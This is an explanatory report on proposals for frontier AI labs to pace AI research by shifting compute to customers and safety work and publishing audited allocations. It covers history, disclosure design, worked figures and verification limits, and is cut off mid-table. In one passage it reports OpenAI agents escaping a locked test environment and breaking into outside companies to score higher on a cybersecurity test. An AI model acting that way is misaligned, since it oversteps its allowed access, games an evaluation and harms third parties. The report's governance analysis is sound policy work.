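# Voluntary compute-reduction deals among AI labs, coordinated through public disclosure: what they could achieve and what they cannot

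## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Voluntary compute reallocation is a proposed way for AI companies to slow the development of more capable systems without a law, a treaty or a contract. Each company would shift some of its computing power from building better models to serving customers and doing safety research, and would publish how it divides the total. Its rivals would read the figures and decide whether to do the same. These companies, known in the field as frontier labs, are the few that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

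### Compute and its uses

AI models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" is the computing power those chips supply. Companies measure it in chip-hours, and because some chips are much faster than others, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI because it is physical. An article in Lawfare lists the reasons, including two that don't apply to algorithms: a large AI project needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it, and a chip's output is easy to measure.

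Labs use compute mainly to train models and to run them. During training, chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the trained model is called inference. External inference serves customers, such as when a chatbot answers a question, while internal inference serves the lab itself, such as when a model writes code for its engineers.

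The proposals also divide compute by purpose. The most detailed one, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), classifies any work that makes models even slightly more capable as "capabilities" research, including work that also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms, making and filtering training data, training runs, and all the internal inference that supports these. Safety research here means work on making AI controllable that adds little to its capabilities. Larsen and Dean, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledge that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. This matters because a limit on capabilities research restricts only the work that someone has classified as capabilities research.

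### Why speed became a concern

Labs now use their models to build the next ones. In June 2026, Anthropic published research showing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If AI systems take over enough of the research, each generation could produce its successor faster than people could. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the very rapid rise in capability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion.

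A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence on how close AI is to automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will do all of their research by 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23 percent.

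There was weaker evidence that all this was already speeding up progress. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models follow a new, higher trend line, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speedup in its own measurements as of August 2026. IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the current trend, for instance if useful data run short.

The fear is that a real acceleration would bring dangers sooner, before anyone had built defences, and that people would oversee less of the work. Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in hacking ability. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps at least that large arrive every week or every day.

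An accident in July 2026 illustrated the second danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said it might be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

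### Three features of the arrangement

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay the arrival of AI of a given capability level. The arrangement examined here is one of many ways to attempt this, and three features distinguish it from the others.

The proposed deals are voluntary. No law requires a lab to take part and no contract binds it to the others, so its managers can change course at any time.

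Under the proposal, labs keep their chips running but use some of them for other work. A lab that trains fewer models can sell the freed capacity to customers or give it to safety researchers, some of whom need a great deal of compute. The lab loses less this way than it would by switching off hardware that cost billions of dollars, but it still gives up some of the progress it would have made.

Finally, each lab acts on what the others publish. Suppose one lab reports that capabilities research took 60 percent of its compute last quarter and 50 percent this quarter. A rival reads the report, decides whether to believe it, and then either cuts its own share or doesn't. The first lab sees that choice in the rival's next report and responds. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, an outside auditor checks the figures. They hope that verified disclosures would let competitors trust a company that claims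 to be pacing, and that a "race to the top" might follow as evidence of danger grows.

Their colleagues had described the same dynamic three months earlier, in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). In that version, each company would publish its level of risk. Once everyone trusts the numbers, they wrote, the situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but all do better if they cooperate over many. Companies could then step down little by little. The footnote calls this very fragile, because any frontier company could defect and set everyone racing again.

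No one proposes the voluntary arrangement as a complete plan. The August paper assumes throughout that the US government enforces the limits, and says only that voluntary pacing "might also be feasible". Larsen and Dean want the disclosures moved as soon as possible to a channel with legal liability for misreporting. Most proponents see voluntary reallocation as something labs could start now, while governments are still deciding.

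A pause would go further and stop progress on capabilities outright. The AI Futures Project would implement one by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers, which makes a pause the extreme case of the same shift in compute. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing instead as choosing how fast to go, and says it would be a blunder to halt and then restart from a worse position. A law could require the same shifts of compute and enforce them with inspectors and penalties. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* outlines one such design, which combines a hard cap on the compute a company may use for internal research with a progressive tax below the cap. A treaty would extend the limits to other countries, above all China. It would need the agreement of at least one more government and take longer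 to set up, but the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year from American restraint alone.

AI could still advance faster under pacing than it does today. IFP proposes that companies move compute and staff only after automated research crosses a preset danger threshold, and expects that even then capabilities might improve much faster than they do now. Lifland calls this conditional pacing. His example of unconditional pacing is a 10 percent cap on the share of compute for AI research, which would hold throughout rapid takeoff. Two labs could both announce that they were pacing and mean policies as different as these.

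### How the idea developed

For years, people who worried about AI said little about slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they would try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but dismissed delaying a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She thought the first guess about whether slowing down was right should be "probably", though she did not claim to know, and that the option deserved serious thought before anyone rejected it. Her list of ways to slow AI down already included moving resources from dangerous research to other research.

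Grace also argued that coordination need not look like a world government. People behave alike for many reasons. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, although many find it handsome, because it would seem odd. Societies have also held back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy. Her examples show that restraint happens, but many of them depended on regulators or strong public disgust, and AI labs face little of either. The nearest precedent on her list is the moratorium that early recombinant-DNA researchers organised on their own experiments, though they were scientists with reputations to protect rather than companies with investors to repay.

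In September 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, turned the general thought into a procedure with five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
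3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The proposal has four versions. Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results, and only public pressure and whistleblowers push them to comply. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with penalties and monitor one another. In the third version, a mutual auditor tests every participant's models and tells all the developers when to stop and resume. Under pausing requirements, a regulator enforces the pauses.

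The present proposals descend directly from voluntary pausing. Alaga and Schuett considered it the easiest version to bring about, because it was close to what labs already did, but they would "strictly prefer" any of the others. They warned that money, prestige and national interest might outweigh public pressure, that developers could run the tests in a way that kept their models below the threshold, and that one company staying out might be enough to cause severe harm. They favoured the mutual auditor, though they noted a worry that agreements between competitors would break antitrust law.

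Compute reallocation changes that design in two ways. It replaces Alaga and Schuett's emergency stop with a continuous shift, so labs don't have to agree on what counts as a failed test before they act. It also adds an auditor to the voluntary version, which had none in their paper. It does nothing about companies that stay out. Their paper also contains an early form of the reallocation idea, in a footnote that relays advice that developers plan in advance how to use the computers a pause would leave idle.

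On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several frontier companies took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph open letter. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

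The letter's signatories drew as much attention as its text. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the number later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Support was uneven across the labs. A tally reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 546 signatures from Anthropic (close to 10 percent of its workforce), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2 percent). Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

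The signatories addressed a government, not their own employers. They did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down. They also named no mechanism, and the word "compute" does not appear in their statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, however, added in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Others signed with misgivings. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking.

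In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on frontier labs to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei discussed the idea in two essays that autumn.

Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project had begun to develop the mechanism. Its August paper, written in about a week, set out four options for a government: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, a rule that only older models may assist in AI research, and a ceiling on each company's assessed risk. In November the group gave priority to disclosure. Lifland argued on 10 November that nearly every form of pacing requires a verified account of how compute is used, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He also argued for slowing research as well as large training runs, because if labs delay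 only the training, better methods accumulate unused and can produce a sudden jump when training resumes. A week later, Larsen and Dean published a design for the reports and proposed a limit on capabilities research.

They roughly estimate that if labs held capabilities research to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027, the intelligence explosion would come about a year later. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

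Whether a year is a long delay depends on what people can finish in it. The letter's signatories wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Larsen and Dean want enough time to establish a lasting regime of regulation. The timing of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project values a month late in the takeoff more than a month early on, because risks are higher by then and more capable AI systems can help with the safety work. A delay loses its value if a competitor outside the arrangement uses it to catch up. How much time would each of these purposes need, and could labs that are free to quit at any moment provide it?

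## What would a lab disclose, and where would the compute go?

The length of any delay depends partly on how much compute the labs take away from capabilities research. Rivals can respond to a cut only if they can see it in figures that are comparable across companies. Larsen and Dean's verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is the most concrete design for producing such figures. They published it quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any one detail. Under VCAD, a company logs everything its chips do, sorts the log into a few categories and publishes the totals. An outside auditor then checks the result.

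### From a log of jobs to a public report

The company first builds a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the job's GPU-hours (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour), the type of chip and the time window. For a research job, the company also records who owns it and which code and datasets it uses. For inference, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and whether the exchange is later used in training. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has promised not to retain the data. In the sample entries on Larsen and Dean's website, a training job takes 96,000 GPU-hours, and one customer's use of a small model takes less than half a GPU-hour.

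Research entries also link to the AI agent that started the job, if there was one, and to any jobs and agents that the job starts. Without these links, the log would be hard to interpret at a company where AI does much of the research. An engineer's short exchange with a coding agent uses little compute, but the agent may then launch experiments that occupy thousands of chips. The links let a reviewer trace those experiments back to the exchange.

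Next, the lab converts its GPU-hours to a single unit, such as H100-equivalents. It may run several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it weights each hour by what the chip can do. No single weight suits every job. Analysts usually compare chips by how much arithmetic they do per second, but *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which affect inference. By this broader index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

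The ratios a lab uses to convert between chip types can change its published compute shares even if every chip keeps doing the same work. Suppose a lab does its research on 100 H100s and serves customers from 100 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 33 percent of the compute. If each counts as four, research takes 20 percent. Larsen and Dean would have every company publish its conversion ratios, so that rivals could recalculate the shares with a common set.

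The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or not. A job counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, so the rule deliberately overcounts. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters less than making sure a company can't achieve large capability gains with the internal compute it reports under other headings.

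Westover and Sheffield (2026) offered a fuller definition with the same bias in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, published the same day as their design. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI, and they don't much mind how the definition treats activities that use little compute. They point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything a lab does as capabilities. They prefer a more complicated rule because it lets labs use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

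If their definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. That would make classification easier, but it has a serious drawback. Safety research would fall under the same cap as training runs and compete with them for compute.

The last estimate is of idle compute, meaning chips that are off or unused. It includes downtime, spare machines kept in case others fail, and new racks that haven't started work. The total includes idle chips, so the published shares are shares of the company's whole inventory. A company could plausibly count some of the time chips sit unused during research as either research or idle compute. Epoch AI notes that research keeps chips less busy than final training runs do, because researchers wait between runs, lose jobs to failures and stop to debug.

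Larsen and Dean imagine a report every two weeks. Besides the allocation and the conversion ratios, it would explain how the company and its auditor reached the figures, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capabilities compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing in any one report. A project that uses a hundredth has a 26 percent chance, which rises to about 84 percent over six reports, or roughly three months. A company would therefore struggle to hide a large project for long, but it could still describe the project misleadingly.

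Larsen and Dean suggest that labs first include the reports in the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish under SB 53, a California law. The reports could later go into financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but not strictly necessary, since an auditor can verify an allocation without showing it to the public. That may be right where a regulator enforces the limit, but rivals in a voluntary arrangement have no regulator to rely on, so they need to see the figures themselves.

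### The categories and a worked example

Larsen and Dean's heading "serving customers" covers inference through a company's websites, its desktop tools and the interface that other businesses' software uses to call its models. Safeguard classifiers are models that check for misuse. Non-capabilities research is research with minimal effects on capabilities, including most of what the scheme would count as safety research. All other research counts as capabilities research. Internal inference includes testing models, running coding agents for staff, and generating the practice attempts that models learn from. The company would split it between capabilities and safety. Their example has no separate line for it, so it presumably falls within the two research totals.

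Customer traffic needs an extra category because the same compute can both serve a customer and produce training data. A company may train its next model on a customer's conversation, either directly or after paraphrasing it. Larsen and Dean show the compute for these conversations separately and add it to the capabilities total. Otherwise a lab could produce its training data through customer accounts and appear to be pacing.

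Their example gives only percentages. The table applies them to a company with one million H100-equivalents, close to the 996,000 that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab was using at the end of 2025.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not trained on | 190,000 (19%) | 510,000 (51%) | +320,000 |
| Customer traffic later trained on | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) | −10,000 |
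| Safeguard classifiers | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) | +70,000 |
| Capabilities research | 640,000 (64%) | 190,000 (19%) | −450,000 |
| Non-capabilities research | 40,000 (4%) | 110,000 (11%) | +70,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 (7%) | 70,000 (7%) | 0 |

The trained-on 2 percent appears to be separate from the 19 percent that serves customers, although a caption in Larsen and Dean's blog version describes it as part of that 19 percent. The shares add up to 100 percent if it is separate, but only 98 if it is not. Treating it as separate also fits the capabilities total of 66 percent that Larsen and Dean give elsewhere, which is 64 plus 2. The 1 percent in the second column is likewise the difference between a capabilities total of 20 percent and a research figure of 19. Customer traffic, including the trained-on share, therefore grows from 21 to 52 percent of compute.

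In this example, 460,000 H100-equivalents move out of capabilities work. About 70 percent of them go to customers, and safeguards and non-capabilities research get about 15 percent each. The figures fit a simple rule in which idle compute stays constant, capabilities compute falls to the target, and every other use is multiplied by the same factor, about 2.7. It makes sense for safeguards to grow with customer traffic, since there is more traffic to check. The rule is harder to defend for safety research, because it bases the increase on how much compute that research had before rather than how much it could use well.

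Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay is based on a 15 percent cap, not the 20 percent in the example. Under the same proportional rule, a 15 percent cap would give capabilities 150,000 H100-equivalents, customers about 550,000, and safeguards and non-capabilities research about 115,000 each.

Both caps are shares of a growing total. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling annually and OpenAI's is tripling. Suppose the million-chip company cut its capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent and its compute then quadrupled in a year. It would finish the year with 800,000 H100-equivalents on capabilities, compared with 660,000 before the cut and the 2.64 million it would have had without the cap. If its compute tripled instead, it would have 600,000. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, but at rates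 close to these, the cap restrains the growth of capabilities research more than it shrinks it.

There is also a case for taking the compute for safety from elsewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Taking extra safety compute from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research delays them and so gives safety researchers more time as well as more compute. The more customers stand to gain from the finished technology, the more they lose from a delay, and the stronger the case for taking the compute from current customers.

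In Gan's baseline, a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same rule cuts it to 14. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research came within one point of these results. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the gains depend on how well extra compute turns into safety knowledge. Still, the result raises doubts about an example that gives customers 320,000 more H100-equivalents and non-capabilities research only 70,000. A company would probably be less willing to volunteer for Gan's rule, because it would give up current sales.

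### Floors, published research and thresholds

The AI Futures Project's August version instead set minimum shares for desired uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which could include compute donated to safety nonprofits. The remaining 5 percent could go to capabilities. For the million-chip company, that means 700,000 H100-equivalents for customers, 250,000 for safety and 50,000 for capabilities. Capabilities research would get a quarter of the compute that the November example allows, and safety research alone would get more than twice what all non-capabilities research gets in that example.

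The August figures leave no share of compute for idle chips or safeguard classifiers. If 7 percent of the company's chips were idle, as in the November example, it could meet both floors only if they applied just to chips in use. This is easy to fix, but it shows how much the meaning of a percentage depends on which chips are counted in the total.

The two versions also treat the line between safety and capabilities differently. The August paper predicted that regulators would find that line very hard to draw, because companies know far more about their own research than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of both. It therefore proposed that companies publish the results and code from everything they ran on the safety share. A lab that used this share to look for a better training method would pay for all the compute and then have to give the method to its competitors. If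 it did the work within its capabilities share, it could keep the method to itself. Labs would therefore have little reason to pass capabilities research off as safety research, and an auditor would only have to check that they had published everything from the safety share.

Mandatory publication can undermine the safety work itself. A lab that must publish all its code won't want to use its best production code and algorithms in safety experiments, so its researchers might study systems that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project was unsure how best to handle this trade-off, but tentatively proposed starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if labs spent all of it on capabilities. Labs would publish everything by default, except code in categories approved beforehand for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers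 could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any capabilities progress was made public. The floor would rise towards 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress.

This removes the motive for disguise, but sincere safety research can still make models more capable, and publishing it passes the improvement to every competitor, including any that have refused to slow down. The group's modelling allowed for some of this by assuming that the 25 percent safety share would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly. It also suggested an alternative in which companies keep the research private while auditors check that it really is about safety and estimate how much any capabilities insights would be worth to the company. This would protect the code, but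 auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

November's sample of 30 project descriptions is a much lighter form of publication. Labs keep their code and can run safety experiments on their best systems, so the work may be more useful. But someone would then have to police the line, and whether outsiders could trust the disclosures depends partly on whether an auditor could do that under pressure.

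The August version was stricter about customer data. A lab could hire another company to generate training data with the lab's models and buy the results back, or it could train on the logs of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that labs should agree to do neither. Larsen and Dean's November design lets a lab train on customer traffic but counts the compute behind that traffic towards capabilities. Under a tight cap, this discourages labs from using customer data, because each chip-hour counted leaves one fewer for research.

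Under IFP's conditional plan, the million-chip company in the example would keep all 640,000 H100-equivalents on capabilities research as long as it stayed below the danger threshold. Above that threshold, incentives would push compute and staff away from the specific automated research that posed severe risks. The company could use those resources to spread existing AI through the economy, by serving more customers and developing new applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system. It could also use them to make automated research safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient to them.

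IFP proposes a threshold partly because it could make agreement easier. People who disagree about pacing often disagree about whether automation will speed up AI at all, and a sceptic who expects automation never to reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to one. But IFP doesn't specify a threshold or the shares that should apply beyond it, and says only that careful analysis should set the thresholds. To know whether the threshold had been reached, rivals would need more than a compute report. They would also need evidence of how far each lab had automated its research and what risks followed, which IFP separately recommends that companies publish.

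A deployment lag limits which models do AI research, not how much compute the research uses. The August paper suggested a lag of perhaps nine months, so that only older models could assist. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, but think it very possible that they will change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a lag has more effect in the long run. VCAD would help with both, since its inference entries record which model ran. An auditor would still have to rule out research done with a newer model through a customer account, or on undeclared chips.

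### How labs divide their compute now

The best public evidence on how labs allocate compute comes from company accounts, which measure spending, not chip-hours. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

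Epoch AI made earlier estimates for Anthropic from press reports, and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their listing documents. The Anthropic estimate for 2025 is somewhat speculative. Epoch AI counted $4.1 billion of reported training costs as research compute and calculated $2.7 billion of inference costs from reported revenue and gross margin. For OpenAI, it concluded from reported figures that research used more compute than inference in 2024 and roughly the same amount in 2025.

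| Company | Period | Research and development | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most | under a third |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

These figures are much coarser than a VCAD report. Research and development in company accounts includes safety research, so none of the figures can be used to check the example's split of 64 percent for capabilities and 4 percent for other research. They also don't cover idle chips. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens it processed for customers and how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. They want the US securities regulator to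 require standard measures of both for investors' sake, much as oil companies must report their production and its cost. Some of the data that investors want would also help a rival check a lab's claim to be pacing.

Prices also distort the shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If it had used most of that capacity for customers, the customer share of its spending would have been larger than the customer share of its chips. Anthropic is also leasing more of its equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the cost over time, so a quarter's expenses match that quarter's compute even less closely.

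Epoch AI's work on research budgets supports the November design's choice to cover more than large training runs. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research compute, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. A limit on large training runs alone would have left most of the research budget unrestricted.

The example company may devote a larger share of its compute to research than the leading American labs do. It uses 21 percent of its compute to serve customers, compared with somewhat under a third of Anthropic's spending in early 2026 and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A lab that devotes less of its compute to research has less to move to other uses. If the million-chip company began with half its compute on capabilities, cutting that share to 20 percent would free 300,000 H100-equivalents instead of 460,000.

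A uniform cap would also be much harder for some companies to meet than for others. OpenAI could meet a 20 percent cap by raising the share of its compute that serves customers from about half to perhaps three-quarters. A company like Z.ai, which spent $183 million on research compute in six months and $9 million on inference, would have to find many times more customers, give most of its chips to safety research, or leave them idle.

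## Could outsiders trust the disclosures?

A lab that wants to look restrained has a reason to misreport its figures, and its rivals know this. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could still limit the error to about 6 percent. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what an auditor has to find out and how rivals would use the result.

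### Declared work and undeclared chips

Lifland says an auditor must establish that the company uses its declared compute as it claims and that it has no undeclared compute. Suppose the million-chip company reports 190,000 H100-equivalents of capabilities research. It could cheat by labelling another 100,000 as safety research, or by running 100,000 more at an undeclared site. The auditor would need to check the log entries to catch the false labels and count chips to find the site.

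*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division in studying how countries could check one another, and splits each task in two. For declared work, inspectors ask whether the operator produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and whether those models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, they ask whether the records cover everything that known data centres do, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

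Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing requires both tasks, including forms that never mention compute. One example is a rule against "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. A lab that breaks the rule has to stop doing something, such as training large models, and someone must then check that none of its data centres is still doing it. A lab could also follow the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the rest. A deployment lag has the same problem, since the auditor would have to know what every chip was running to be sure that none was using a newer model for AI research.

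Lifland allows one exception, which is switching the chips off. An inspector wouldn't need to check what a switched-off data centre is computing, but would still have to look for undeclared data centres. The same is true of a cap on the number of chips a company may own. Delaying public releases needs no audit, since anyone can see when a model comes out. However, the lab could still use the unreleased model for its own research, so the delay would affect customers more than AI development. Lifland grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could verify a delay to large training runs without full compute accounts, but such a delay wouldn't limit the rest of a lab's research.

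Verification matters in these deals because one lab's restraint depends on another's. A lab that slowed down regardless of what its rivals did would not need to prove it to them.

So the argument is strongest for limits on compute. Larsen and Dean, who put it more carefully than Lifland does, consider something like VCAD plainly necessary for compute restrictions and "highly desirable" for everything else. For a rule about safeguards, most of the evidence would come from examining the safeguards, and the compute accounts would close a loophole.

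### Work that is hard to classify

Even an auditor with a complete log has to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work to meet three conditions. Restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the restriction should still do so when companies adjust or rename their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

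Disclosures are harder to check when research serves both safety and capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, such work counts as capabilities research, which settles how to classify a project once everyone agrees on the facts. But the auditor still has to judge whether a project described as pure safety research will make models more capable, and the researchers themselves may not know until they have finished.

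The disclosed figures can be wrong even if nobody lies. If a project gets more chips when its owner calls it safety research, the owner will tend to call it that, and a manager with a target to meet will tend to agree. Larsen and Dean's two main worries are misclassified research and the use of outside compute, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each report that they are doing neither.

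Outsiders can observe in the hardware whether chips are training a model or running one, but this distinction is much less useful than it was when labs improved their models mainly by training bigger ones, as Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, did better on hard mathematics problems when it used more compute on each answer. Ord cites evidence that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much initial training.

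An earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb for the trade, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of initial training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and its owner gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. The model then performs roughly like one that took 10²⁷ operations to train. The rule has limits because many methods of using extra inference compute stop helping beyond some point. Still, a lab could gain a good deal of capability for its internal research without a new training run.

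Inference can also generate training data. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Given a position, its base model suggested likely moves and estimated who would win. A search program ran the model thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, which produced better play than the model could manage alone. This combination played 25,000 games against itself, and the developers trained the model to predict which moves the search had chosen and who had won. The improved model made the next round of search stronger, and the process repeated. The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification.

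Language models rarely have a final score to learn from, but a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so a lab can generate many attempts and train on the good ones. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1, and that xAI used about the same amount of compute for Grok 4's initial training as for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

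Proof that a data centre ran "only inference" therefore wouldn't show that it did no capabilities research. The auditor would have to track where the outputs went, which is difficult because a set of worked solutions may take enormous amounts of compute to produce but fits on a few disks and can be moved anywhere.

Labs could also hide research in customer accounts. A contractor could rent a lab's model like any other customer, use it to run experiments and pass the results back to the lab, which would report the compute as customer service. A lab could instead use a competitor's model for its research. The competitor would then report the compute as customer service, and the lab that benefited would report nothing. To catch this, an auditor would need to see what a lab buys as well as what it runs, and preferably compare notes with other labs' auditors. Some customers have contracts under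 which the lab keeps no transcripts, so an auditor may have no text from them to examine.

Labs also use chips that belong to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, and Strauss and O'Reilly point out that more than 40 percent of its revenue comes through those companies' cloud marketplaces. When the two wrote in November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts for computing power with its stock market documents. Without such contracts, an outsider can't list the chips to check a log against.

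When a lab rents compute, the cloud provider has records too. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already hold information that can show what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it takes. An auditor could compare these records with the lab's. They would be good evidence of how much compute the lab used but weaker evidence of what it was for, since a provider that sees inference can't tell from that alone whom it serves. Labs that rent from Google also compete with it, so they may not want it to learn more about their work. Chips abroad are harder to check, because a foreign provider may have no duty to answer an American auditor. Inference also spreads across many sites more easily than training does, so watching only the largest data centres would miss some of it.

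### Who could check, and how soon

The available checks differ in what they can reveal, and the ones that need the least trust are the furthest from use.

| Means of checking | What it can show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company's own claim, and whether it stays consistent over time | Usable now, but not independent |
| Staff who speak up | False labels, secret projects and hidden chips, if someone knows of them | Usable now, but depends on protection for staff |
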